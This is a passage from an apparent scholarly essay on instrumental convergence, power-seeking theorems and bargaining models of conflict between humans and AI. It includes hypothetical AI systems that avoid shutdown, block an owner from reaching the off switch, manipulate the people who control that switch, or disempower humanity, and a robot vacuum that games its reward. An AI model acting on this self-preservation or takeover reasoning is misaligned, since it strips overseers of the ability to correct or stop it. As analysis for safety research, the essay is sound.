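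Bostrom allows for other exceptions. An agent without advanced technology may do better to use what it has than to gather more, and an agent among equally strong rivals may find that its rivals have already taken everything. Greater intelligence isn't always worth having either. For example, the larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its brain.

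An agent has reason to keep its options open because it doesn't know what it will learn later. If the robot can reach the kitchen by either of two corridors, and one may turn out to be blocked, it does better to leave both doors unlocked. Having an extra option can't make the best available choice worse unless keeping that option has a drawback.

These arguments assume that the agent is good enough at instrumental reasoning to notice what would help it, but not that it is cold or unemotional. A devoted nurse also has to stay alive, and needs medicines, money and a way to reach the patient. Omohundro called tendencies to seek such means "drives", but Bostrom thinks the word misleads by suggesting an inner urge. He points out that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, yet people with very different aims do so to avoid trouble that would interfere with those aims.

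### When we know nothing about the goal

The examples suggest that agents with most possible goals will prefer to keep their options open. We can test this in a simple case. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The first leads to a single outcome, and the second lets the agent pick its favourite of n other outcomes. We know nothing about what the agent wants, so we draw the utilities of all n + 1 outcomes at random, in a way that favours none of them and never produces a tie.

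1. One of the n + 1 outcomes has the highest utility.
2. Because the draw favours no outcome, each has a probability of 1/(n + 1) of being the highest.
3. The agent opens the first door only if the outcome behind it is the highest, which has a probability of 1/(n + 1).
4. So the agent opens the second door with probability 1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1).

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, and its goal is drawn at random, so that each outcome behind the doors is equally likely to be its favourite. If there is one outcome behind each door, the probability that it chooses the second door is 1/2. If there are three outcomes behind the second door and still one behind the first, the probability is 3/4, and with 99 it is 99 percent. If the first door means that the agent is switched off, and the second means that it stays on and can reach many outcomes, then most agents with randomly drawn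 goals will choose to stay on.

The probability that an agent prefers the second door doesn't measure how strong that preference is. If we draw each utility uniformly between 0 and 1, the single outcome is worth 0.5 on average, and the best of nine is worth 0.9. An agent with these goals might accept a real risk to reach the second door. If we draw the utilities between 0.50 and 0.51, the average gain falls from 0.4 to 0.004. The agent will still choose the second door 90 percent of the time, but it will give up almost nothing to reach it.

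The calculation also depends on drawing utilities without favouring any outcome, and developers don't choose goals that way. Suppose they train a robot to accept being switched off when its owner asks. Say the training has a 95 percent chance of making this the outcome that the robot most prefers, and otherwise leaves its goals as random as before. The robot then accepts with this probability:

P(accepts) = 0.95 + 0.05 × 1/(n + 1)

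With nine alternatives this is 95.5 percent, and with 99 it is 95.05 percent. The 90 extra options make almost no difference because the result now depends mainly on how well the training worked. If the robot is very powerful, though, a failure rate of nearly 5 percent is still alarming.

Training can also make an agent more likely to avoid being switched off. A robot that is rewarded for delivering coffee, and never for stopping, may learn a goal that requires it to stay on. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) describes a mathematical argument of this kind by Krakovna and Kramar. Many goals would lead an agent to behave well in training, so we may not know which of them it has learned. Krakovna and Kramar argue that an agent with one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. They need an assumption about which of these goals the agent learns, but they don't need to treat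 every imaginable goal as equally likely.

### The power-seeking theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) proves a much more general result. It uses a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step, with a finite set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each state. A reward function R gives every state a number, and the agent collects the reward of each state it visits. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the agent cares about later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90 percent of its value.

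Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Let V*(s, γ) be the most discounted reward that an agent can collect from state s. Then:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives that reward wherever it goes next, and the fraction at the front turns a discounted total into an average per step.

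If we draw each state's reward uniformly at random between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. Both values equal n/(n + 1), where n is the number of places where the agent can settle.

These numbers depend on the draw. If we were certain that only the shutdown state carried a reward, that state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues avoid relying on one draw by taking any reward function and listing every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. Each reassignment then gets one vote on a question, such as which of two actions is better. They write f ≥<sub>most</sub> g when the following is true for every reward function they might start from:

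(number of reassignments where f > g) ≥ (number of reassignments where f < g)

Suppose an agent can end up in a kitchen, in a garden or switched off, and each outcome gets one of the rewards 3, 1 and 0. There are six ways to assign the rewards, and being switched off gets the 3 in two of them. In the other four, the agent gets the most reward by staying on.

The theorem about keeping options open compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment. Suppose that, if we relabel the states, the futures available after going right include a copy of every future available after going left. Then, whatever the discount rate:

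P(going right is optimal) ≥<sub>most</sub> P(going left is optimal)

The proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes left better, exchanging the rewards of the states on the left with those of their copies on the right makes right better. Each reward function that favors left therefore has its own counterpart that favors right, so those favoring left can't outnumber those favoring right. Under the same conditions, going right usually leads to more power as well.

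Turner and colleagues apply a related result to shutdown. For any given state, most reward functions lead an agent that cares only about its average reward over an unlimited time to end up somewhere else. Shutdown is a single state that no action can leave, so most reward functions lead the agent to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, an agent that runs into a ghost stays in the "game over" state. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although most of them are nothing like the game's own scoring.

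The paper's results apply to agents that act optimally in finite environments, and trained systems rarely act optimally. Developers also try to choose good reward functions, which may be exceptions to the results. Nor are the results true by definition, because the option that gives more power can be the worse choice. In one example, a road leads to a place from which the agent can settle in any of three spots, and another leads more directly to two of them. The first road gives more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but it is the better choice only a third of the time, when the best spot is the one the second road doesn't reach.

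Thorstad objects to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent might, for example, count sheep. The agent can move around in Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of every future available elsewhere, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Thorstad concludes that Turner and colleagues face a dilemma. Either we can make dangerous machines harmless by offering them Dreamland, or a sensible agent will see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, in which case we can learn little about what it will do by counting states.

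The second answer is surely right, and it weakens the case for applying the theorem to real machines. But the argument about the coffee robot still stands, because it doesn't depend on counting anything. The robot avoids both Dreamland and the off switch because neither leads to coffee.

Thorstad also objects that reassigning an agent's rewards doesn't tell us what the agent wants or could easily have wanted. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a mugger, but it doesn't follow that he was lucky not to become one. Adding other crimes, such as blackmail and murder, would create many more reassignments that favour crime without making him more likely to commit one. He thinks a superintelligent machine with reasonably good training would be in a similar position.

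### Why power can't rank every option

The philosopher Christian Tarsney tried to find out how much of the argument remains if we assume as little as possible about goals and environments. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, he considers any finite sequence of choices and chance events that ends in one of a fixed set of outcomes. His "random agent" maximises expected utility, and we draw its utility function under three conditions:

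- **Symmetry:** the draw favours no outcome, so exchanging the utilities of two outcomes gives an equally likely utility function.
- **Regularity:** the draw doesn't rule out any range of utility functions in advance.
- **Non-uniformity:** the agent almost certainly doesn't value all outcomes equally, since it would then have no goal.

A plan for such a sequence gives every outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. The more lotteries an agent can choose from, the more power it has. Tarsney asks how reliably random agents choose the more powerful of two positions. Power is weakly convergent if they are at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other, strictly convergent if they are more likely to choose it, and absolutely convergent if they choose it with probability 1. Each definition must hold for every draw that meets the three conditions.

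The answer depends on what "more lotteries" means. In the table, L(A) is the set of lotteries available from position A, and π is a relabelling of the outcomes.

| A gives more power than B if | In symbols | Strength of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and others | L(B) ⊂ L(A) | Strict |
| A also allows a small change in any direction from each of B's lotteries | L(B) ⊂ interior of L(A) | Absolute |
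| A offers a relabelled copy of B's lotteries, and others | π(L(B)) ⊂ L(A) | Weak |
| A also allows a small change in any direction from each lottery in that copy | π(L(B)) ⊂ interior of L(A) | Strict |

The result in the first row holds because an agent in position A can always do what it would have done in B, and some agents can do better. In the second row, every agent can do better by taking the lottery it would have chosen in B and shifting a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. An agent will therefore give up something, or take some risk, to reach such a position.

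Survival roughly fits the first row, if we suppose that a surviving agent could do nothing and so leave the world as it would have been had the agent been destroyed. Free information fits too, because an agent can ignore what it has learned. General resources such as money, energy and computing power come closer to the second row, though only in an idealised case where they help with every goal.

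Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. The first two rows can't rank such positions, and the last two, which allow relabelling, can rank only some of them. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still reliably predict which one random agents will tend to choose. His proof works for any number of outcomes from three upwards. With four, it compares these two positions:

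| | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do | Rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each | Raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each |
| Expected utility for an agent that is easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 5/6 |
| Expected utility for an agent that is hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

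An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, so it chooses A. An agent that is hard to please wants the one good outcome, so it chooses B. Suppose we know that an agent is easy to please but not which outcome it dislikes. The draw still favours no outcome, and the agent always chooses A. If we know only that it is hard to please, it always chooses B. A measure of power that ignores goals has to give one verdict on A and B, and that verdict will be wrong for one kind of agent. (These two draws break the regularity condition, but Tarsney points out that draws very close to them satisfy it.)

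The difficulty is smaller when an agent could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. Every expected utility maximiser values absolute power at least as much as any other position, because it makes every lottery over outcomes available. The ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty is almost as attractive.

How much an agent will risk for such power depends on what it already has. In the example above, an agent that is hard to please and in position B has an expected utility of 1/2. If a bid for absolute power would give it a utility of 1 on success and 0 on failure, it would make the bid whenever the chance of success was above 1/2. An agent that is easy to please and in position A is already certain of a utility of 1, so it would take no risk.

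Tarsney therefore thinks the argument is most predictive for machines that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and much less predictive if future machines have many rivals, as people do now. In that world, even the most powerful individuals can't come close to absolute power, and pursuing power is risky and may rule out other good things, such as a quiet private life.

### Gallow's weak tendencies

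Some philosophers think even this is too generous. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow supposes that an unknown machine's desires are random and asks what it would then be likely to do. He first separates two claims that Bostrom's definition conflates, that something would be useful to have and that it would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. A superintelligent machine whose only goal is to bring you milk as soon as possible shouldn't stop to gather resources or improve itself, because that would delay the milk.

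Gallow argues that anyone who says gathering resources would cost a superintelligence very little is assuming something about its desires, because a cost is something an agent doesn't want. He adds that defining power as an ability that costs nothing doesn't help, because power would then be useful for any goal only in the sense that free birthday candles are.

His random draw of the machine's desires has three features. On average, the desires are no better satisfied in one possible world than in another. In each world, they are as likely to be better satisfied than average as to be worse satisfied by the same amount. How much the machine likes one world is also independent of how much it likes the others. In any single decision with fixed consequences, such as the choice between the two doors when each leads to one outcome, the machine is then exactly as likely to prefer option A to option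 B as the reverse.

Gallow finds that agents with randomly chosen desires lean towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving their own desires, and towards choices that give them more choices later. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the general idea behind the second tendency, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

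The first tendency, to favour options that leave less to chance, appears when there are three or more options. An option with uncertain results averages over good and bad outcomes, so it is seldom the best or the worst. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the option that leaves least to chance is the best about 38 percent of the time, and the other two are best about 33 and 29 percent of the time. This tendency may not favour survival, because a new and disruptive machine might make the future less predictable by staying on.

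The tendency towards having more choices later is the same effect as with the two doors. Gallow accepts that in particular decisions it may coincide with survival or gaining resources, but he finds no general tendency towards either. He concludes that if a machine's desires are random, we shouldn't think it more likely than not to make choices that promote its survival.

Gallow's disagreement with Tarsney is partly about what counts as the same outcome. Tarsney's idealisation treats staying on and doing nothing as equivalent to being destroyed, so survival only adds possibilities. Gallow lets the machine care about the difference, so it might prefer being off to standing idle. Survival then helps a random agent only if it brings further choices that matter to the agent. A robot that will spend the rest of its life in a locked cupboard faces one outcome if it survives and one if it is destroyed,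 so survival gives it no further choices.

Clark replies to Gallow that the case for survival doesn't require a random draw. If a goal takes time to achieve, stopping the agent early makes success less likely, whatever the goal is and however the agent came to have it. This is a general form of the coffee robot's argument, and it is a better foundation than the random draw. Clark concedes that it shows only the direction of the incentive, not its size, so it can't predict what an agent will do. The argument also depends on the agent regarding its goal as settled and not expecting people to correct its mistakes. If the robot thinks its owner will switch it off only when something has gone wrong, it has a reason not to disable the switch.

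### From useful to catastrophic

If most agents tend to seek power, a further step is needed before we should expect disaster. Thorstad splits the instrumental convergence thesis into three claims:

- **Goal realisation:** things such as power would make many different final goals easier to achieve.
- **Goal pursuit:** many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

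Thorstad uses money to illustrate the gaps. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people pursue some money, few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks most people don't try because the prospect doesn't appeal to them, and not just because they would fail.

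To disempower people permanently, a machine would therefore need both a use for power and so little concern for people that it would accept that outcome. Many misaligned systems wouldn't meet this condition. A system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much, for instance, would be misaligned but not dangerous. Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would be serious enough. A machine might give far too little weight to people losing control, or it might value something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighed that loss. For example, if a machine valued each paperclip at 1 and human disempowerment at minus a trillion, it would accept disempowering people once doing so let it make more than a trillion extra paperclips.

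Thorstad is right that neither the coffee robot nor the theorems establish this. But the bank example works because he has other values to weigh against the money, whereas Bostrom's pi calculator has none. How closely a real machine will resemble Thorstad depends on the values its training has given it. Power-seeking could also be a serious concern even if it is less common than the phrase "many intelligent agents" suggests. Tarsney notes that even odds that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. A society can live with a few bank robbers because its police can overpower them, but it might not be able to overpower the machine.

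Clark also argues that scruples about harming people may not stop a machine from taking control away from them. A machine that wanted everyone to be well would have no reason to destroy humanity, but it could still gain by influencing the few people able to switch it off so that they never did, while leaving their formal authority intact. This argument also applies only to a machine that treats its goal as settled and sees no benefit in human correction.

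Sharadin raises a more basic philosophical objection in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. He says Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and considers whether existing accounts can support the argument's frightening conclusions. For forecasting, though, the most important unknown is how much weight real machines give to people and to human control.

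### How reasoning and goals combine

Bostrom argues that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would help it reach its goal. Whether this is good for us depends on the goal. Suppose a child is standing between the coffee robot and its owner, and the owner reaches for the off switch.

| | Poor reasoner | Good reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants what its owner wants** | Fails to see the danger to the child, but lets the owner switch it off | Sees the danger and goes round the child, or stops |
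| **Wants only to deliver the coffee** | Fails to see the danger, and fails to see what the owner is about to do | Sees both, and blocks the owner's way if that makes delivery more likely |

Better reasoning makes the robot in the first row more useful and the robot in the second row more dangerous. Making the second robot less rational would make it easier to stop, but it would still be a bad robot to have around a child. Giving it feelings wouldn't solve the problem either, unless they were about the child.

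Seeking power isn't hostile in itself. A robot that shares its owner's goals also needs a charged battery and a clear path, and its owner is glad when it gets them. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get any topping by suggesting it. Each has absolute power over the order, and nobody loses by it. If they wanted different toppings and none would give way, one friend could be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others couldn't prevent it.

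Agents with opposed goals therefore have a reason to compete for power, and better reasoning will make them better competitors. But a good reasoner will also notice when it would lose more by fighting than it could gain, and may prefer to share.

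## When rational agents with opposed goals fight

Two good reasoners who want the same territory have a reason not to fight over it, because fighting destroys things that either could have used. This is true even if their goals are completely opposed and neither cares about the other. Rival countries usually settle their disputes without war, and political scientists have studied when competition does turn into open conflict.

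### Why a deal usually beats a fight

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational leaders go to war when both sides know beforehand that they will suffer losses. Suppose countries A and B each want the whole of a territory worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60 percent chance of winning all of it, and each side loses 10 from the fighting, whoever wins.

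- A expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from fighting, so it prefers any split that gives it more than 50.
- B expects 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 from fighting, so it prefers any split that gives it more than 30, which leaves A with less than 70.

Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both sides than fighting. If p is A's chance of winning, and c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> are the costs to each side, both sides prefer to give A a share x whenever

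100p − c<sub>A</sub> < x < 100p + c<sub>B</sub>

The width of this range is the sum of the two costs, here 20, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. Fearon measures the costs relative to what a side stands to gain, so they depend on that side's goals. If A cared so much about territory that the same damage counted as only 1, it would hold out for 59 instead of 50. The two sides could still make a deal, but B would get less out of it.

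Fearon assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that the prize can be divided. A machine whose goal required the whole territory would break the second assumption, since 69 percent of the territory would be useless to it. A lottery that gave A the whole territory with a probability of 60 percent could still avoid a war, because each side would have the same chance of winning as in a fight and would save the 10. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses have shared out construction contracts this way. But the loser might refuse to accept the result, and Powell (2006) argued that disputes over indivisible prizes are really problems of keeping promises.

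Pure spite leaves no deal that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose A's only goal is for B to do as badly as possible. Fighting would leave B with 30 on average, so A rejects any deal that gives B more than 30, and B rejects any deal that gives it less. *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay about how AI might end wars between great powers, treats such spite as an exception and calls it rather contrived.

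### Disagreeing about who would win

The deal can fail if the two sides disagree about the odds. Suppose A thinks it has a 90 percent chance of winning, while B thinks A's chance is only 40 percent. A expects 90 − 10 = 80 from fighting, so it will accept no less than 80. B expects 60 − 10 = 50, so it will leave A no more than 50, and no split satisfies both.

A smaller disagreement can still leave room for a deal. If A put its chance of winning at 70 percent and B put A's chance at 60, A would accept any share above 60 percent and B would concede any share below 70. A deal becomes impossible only when the gap between the two estimates, in percentage points, is larger than the two sides' combined costs of fighting.

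Rational opponents could try to close the gap by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to lie. Suppose A knows whether its chance of winning is 90 percent or 30 percent, and B knows only that the two are equally likely. A strong A will fight unless it gets at least 80. If B gives 80 to anyone who claims to be strong, a weak A will say so too, and B will always end up with 20. If B offers 21 instead, a weak A accepts, because it expects only 20 from fighting, and B keeps 79. A strong A fights, and B expects 10 − 10 = 0. Offering 21 therefore gives B 39.5 on average, almost twice what it gets by offering 80, even though it leads to war half the time.

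Baliga and Sjöström (2024) report a general result of this kind in *Causes of War*, a survey of this research. If both sides know the balance of power, they can divide the prize in proportion to their strength (60 to 40 in the first example), and both will prefer that to war. If one side has private information about the balance of power, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace.

Fearon's historical example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chance at 50 percent if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It couldn't use this knowledge in the negotiations, because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts, and explaining the plan of attack would have helped Russia defeat Japan.

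### When one side is getting stronger

A deal can also fail when both sides agree about the odds. Suppose again that A has a 60 percent chance of winning today, but both sides know that this will rise to 90 percent before they settle the division. B expects 30 from fighting now. If it waits, A will expect 80 from fighting and accept nothing less, so B will get at most 20 and does better to fight now.

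Both sides would gain from a binding agreement. If A could commit to taking only 65, B would get 35 instead of 30, and A would get 65 instead of the 50 it expects from fighting today. But once A is stronger, it will have reason to demand more, and B knows this. A could hand over some of the territory in advance, but it could later threaten to take that back.

Fearon points out that B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not necessarily because it fears an invasion. Neither side has misjudged the other or reasoned badly. Political scientists call the general pattern the Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power.

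### Why Goldstein expects trouble between people and machines

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this model to people and AI systems with conflicting goals. He considers systems with roughly human-level power that can anticipate what their opponents will do. He argues that shifts in power and disagreement about the odds would both be more serious than they usually are between countries.

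Countries can often study each other's weapons and remember earlier wars, but nobody has fought a war against AI systems. A system's score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a chance of victory, and biological weapons might do nothing to software. Researchers understand little about how AI systems arrive at their plans, and the systems can behave unpredictably in new situations.

Goldstein accepts that this uncertainty need not cause a war. Two sides that both guess 60 percent, with little confidence, can still make a deal. He therefore gives reasons why their guesses would differ:

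- People and machines may analyse the same data in different ways. Goldstein says they may have "very different epistemologies".
- People may be overconfident. Those who assume that AI systems will always be docile servants may think that they are certain to win.
- Each side has a reason to bluff, and bluffing may have more effect when the truth is so hard to check.

He expects power to shift because AI systems keep improving. Models get better fairly predictably with more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems can help design better ones. The sudden jumps worry him most, because rational opponents may be able to adjust to a gradual change by bargaining.

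Some of the likely disputes would also be about power itself, so any compromise would change the balance of power it was based on. An AI system that agreed to keep an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and people would be weaker if they agreed to let the system improve itself.

An off-switch may also reward whoever acts first. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A has a 75 percent chance of winning if it strikes first and a 45 percent chance if B does, and each side loses the equivalent of 10 percent of the stakes by fighting. A then needs at least 65 percent of the stakes to hold back, but B will leave it no more than 55 percent, so any split gives at least one of them a reason to attack.

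*Freeing Thucydides* suggests that AI could act as an enforcer that both sides trust. People within a country can rely on contracts because courts punish anyone who breaks them, but rival powers have no such authority over them. An AI system with fixed rules and control of the weapons might fill that role. The essay is mainly about rivalry between human powers, and its solution is harder to apply between people and machines. People would have to trust an AI system to enforce promises made by AI systems, and their distrust of such systems is the source of the problem. The essay concedes that inspecting a model's internal numbers doesn't reveal how it will behave, but argues that a deal needs only enough verification to be better than the alternative.

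Goldstein is still concerned that a war between people and machines would be hard to limit. He models the choice as a game, in which the numbers are each side's payoffs, with side 1's first.

| | Side 2 fights a total war | Side 2 fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **Side 1 fights a total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **Side 1 fights a limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Both sides do best if both hold back. But if side 1 thinks side 2 will hold back with probability q, fighting a limited war has an expected value of 0.4q for side 1, and fighting a total war has an expected value of 0.1 + 0.2q. Side 1 will therefore hold back only if q is above one half. Human armies often manage to hold back by relying on limits that both sides recognise, such as sparing civilians or stopping at a river. AI systems may have no civilians or cities, so people would have nothing comparable to spare in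 return.

Fearon doubts that coordination problems cause wars on their own. He thinks two sides that want the same outcome should be able to coordinate by talking. That seems right for both people and machines, as long as each side can believe the other, so this part of Goldstein's argument depends on the other two parts.

As remedies, he suggests better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on how fast they grow, and possibly a physical territory for AI systems, such as Antarctica, so that there would be a border to respect. He also recommends designing AI systems that analyse information as people do.

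### When a difference in reasoning causes the fight

Goldstein's point about different epistemologies is an exception to the claim about goals, because here the style of reasoning does matter. In the territory example, we can keep the goals, the losses from fighting and the evidence the same and change only how each side estimates the odds. They can make a deal if both estimate 60 percent, but they fight if one estimates 90 and the other 40.

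Opposed goals are still part of the cause, since the two sides would not be considering war if they agreed about who should have the territory. But most agents have some use for resources, so differences in reasoning could decide whether many ordinary disputes turn violent.

The danger here comes from the two sides' different estimates, not from one side's logic, so it does not support the clash claim. Two strictly logical machines with different information could also fight. If both sides wrongly believed that A had a 90 percent chance of winning, they could still settle on any split that gave A more than 80.

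Human overconfidence comes closest to the original worry. Suppose A is a machine that correctly puts its chance of winning at 60 percent, and B is a group of people who are sure they will win. The people expect 100 − 10 = 90 from fighting, so they will offer the machine no more than 10, while the machine expects 50 from fighting. A perfectly rational machine would then fight because people were irrational. But their mistake is a false belief about their chances, and their values could be entirely sensible. Better evidence could prevent the war if the machine could demonstrate its strength without revealing how to defeat it.

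According to Fearon, perfectly rational agents would not have this problem. Under the standard but strict definition of rationality he uses, two agents with the same information about an uncertain event must give it the same probability. If their analysts reach different answers because the world is complicated, that is bounded rationality, meaning reasoning with limited abilities. Goldstein assumes that both sides rationally pursue their goals, so his argument about epistemologies works only if "rational" means instrumentally rational. Each side chooses well given its estimate of the odds, but at least one estimate is flawed, or the two sides started from different assumptions.

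### Aumann's agreement theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem about when rational people can hold different beliefs. Two people start with the same prior, meaning they give an event the same probability before either sees any evidence. Each then learns something different and revises that probability. If the revised probabilities are common knowledge, they must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the two probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

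Another rational person's estimate is itself evidence. Suppose A and B both start by giving A a 50 percent chance of winning. Each then receives a separate secret report that predicts the winner correctly 80 percent of the time. A's report predicts that A will win, so A raises its estimate to 80 percent. B's report predicts that A will lose, so B lowers its estimate to 20 percent. With costs of 10 each, A now wants at least 70 and B will leave A at most 30.

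If they announce their estimates honestly, each can infer the other's report. The two reports are equally reliable and point in opposite directions, so they cancel out and both estimates return to 50 percent. A now accepts anything above 40, and B will leave A anything below 60, so they can make a deal.

They still want different things. Each would like the whole territory and would rather have 59 than 41. Aumann's theorem is about beliefs and doesn't make preferences converge, so the two identical chess engines could agree exactly about which side is winning and still be opponents.

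Aumann's proof also depends on demanding conditions. Harvey Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies four further assumptions, including that the two people have common knowledge of which prior they share and how each of them revises it. People and machines may not start from the same prior, and each may doubt that the other reasons well. In a negotiation they also have reasons to lie about their estimates, as a weak A does when it claims to be strong.

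If people and machines both reasoned better and could believe each other, a war caused by misjudged odds would be less likely. But they could still fight over a shift in power. In the example where A's chance rises from 60 to 90 percent, B still attacks even though the two sides agree about every probability.

### When one side is far stronger

Many people who worry about superintelligent machines object that bargaining requires comparable power. Goldstein largely agrees, so he limits his argument to systems with human-level power. He says that models of strategic conflict don't apply to people stepping on ant-hills, because the stronger side loses less by fighting as the gap in power grows.

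Deals become very one-sided when one side is much stronger. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and A has a 99.9 percent chance of winning a fight and would lose only 0.1 by fighting. A expects 99.8 from a fight, so it would reject any deal that gives B more than 0.2. *Freeing Thucydides* is right that even an overwhelmingly stronger side prefers some settlement to a fight, but that settlement may be worth very little to the weaker side. If the prize were the Earth's land, 0.2 percent of it could not feed today's population, though 0.2 percent of a galaxy would be plenty.

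Some people reply that the stronger side would gain from trade. According to the economic principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trading even if one is better at everything. Say a machine can make 100 computer chips or 100 loaves of bread in an hour, and a person can make one chip or five loaves. The machine gives up one chip for every loaf it bakes, so it saves a chip if it buys three loaves from the person for two chips. The person gets chips that would have taken two hours to make.

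*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* objects that this arithmetic assumes the person stays alive. If the field that feeds the person could instead power another machine that makes 100 loaves an hour, taking the field is worth much more than buying the bread. The essay compares people to horses, whose owners didn't always find them worth the cost of their hay. *AGI and War* argues that powerful people today mostly trade with the powerless because killing them would destroy the most valuable thing there is to gain. Human labour currently accounts for most of the value of production, though advanced AI could change that.

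The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, nevertheless argues that a much stronger machine with no concern for people may still hold back. His machine wants zinc for making paperclips, and people own the zinc. If they can punish theft at a bearable cost, the machine will buy the zinc. Thompson then makes people weaker step by step:

- **The machine is too strong to punish, but it has rivals.** People can move to a rival that takes less from them, so each machine limits its theft to keep them.
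- **A single machine rules, and people can't leave.** If it cares enough about the future, it will take only part of what they produce each year, because people who lose everything will produce less.
- **The machine has no long-term stake in people.** They can refuse to produce more than they need to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing. The machine then does better to pay in advance for goods that don't exist yet.

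Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three things at once: people can't punish the machine, they can't escape, and the machine is short-sighted.

Suppose the single ruling machine in his case can either take 100 now and get nothing afterwards, or take 40 every year forever, starting now. If it values each year's 40 at 90 percent of the year before's, the yearly option is worth 40/(1 − 0.9) = 400 to it, so it leaves people enough to carry on. If it values each year's 40 at only half of the year before's, the yearly option is worth 80, so it takes everything now.

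But the machine may be able to replace people with factories. If these yielded 70 a year from the same land, they would be worth 700 to a patient machine, which would keep people only if the change cost more than 300. Patience would then be bad for people, because a machine that cared about the future would have more reason to pay for the factories. The other two cases also assume that people produce something worth having. Rival machines won't compete for people whose work they don't need, and threatening to stop work won't help people if machines can do it more cheaply.

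## Can a machine tell human mistakes from human values?

Human irrationality causes trouble for a machine whose only goal is to help us, because much of its evidence about what we want is what we do, including our mistakes. Suppose a smoker named Nora buys cigarettes every evening, throws away the rest of the pack every morning, and tells her friends she wants to quit. A machine that does her shopping has to decide whether to buy cigarettes, and if it decides wrongly, it will work against her while trying to help her.

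### Inferring goals from behaviour

Programmers can give a machine a goal by writing down what earns it points, but they can easily leave something out. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes a programmer who wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture. He rewarded it for speed and penalised it whenever its front bumper hit something, so it started driving backwards.

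Inverse reinforcement learning avoids the need to write the goal down. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people supply a reward function and the machine works out how to behave. In the inverse version, the machine watches someone and looks for a reward function that would explain that behavior. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, and researchers have since used the method to train machines to play video games by watching people.

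A machine can't be certain of a person's goals from their behaviour, even if the person never makes a mistake. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh give three reasons in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Any behaviour is consistent with being indifferent to everything. Doubling all of a person's rewards doesn't change how they should act. Two different goals can also lead to the same behaviour, as when Nora walks home along the river, which is both the shortest route and the prettiest.

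Some of this doubt is harmless because a machine only needs a reward function that leads to the same behaviour as Nora's, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. Doubt about the river shrinks with more observations, because roadworks may one day make the river path the longer one. But this reasoning assumes that Nora chooses well.

### Four explanations of one smoker

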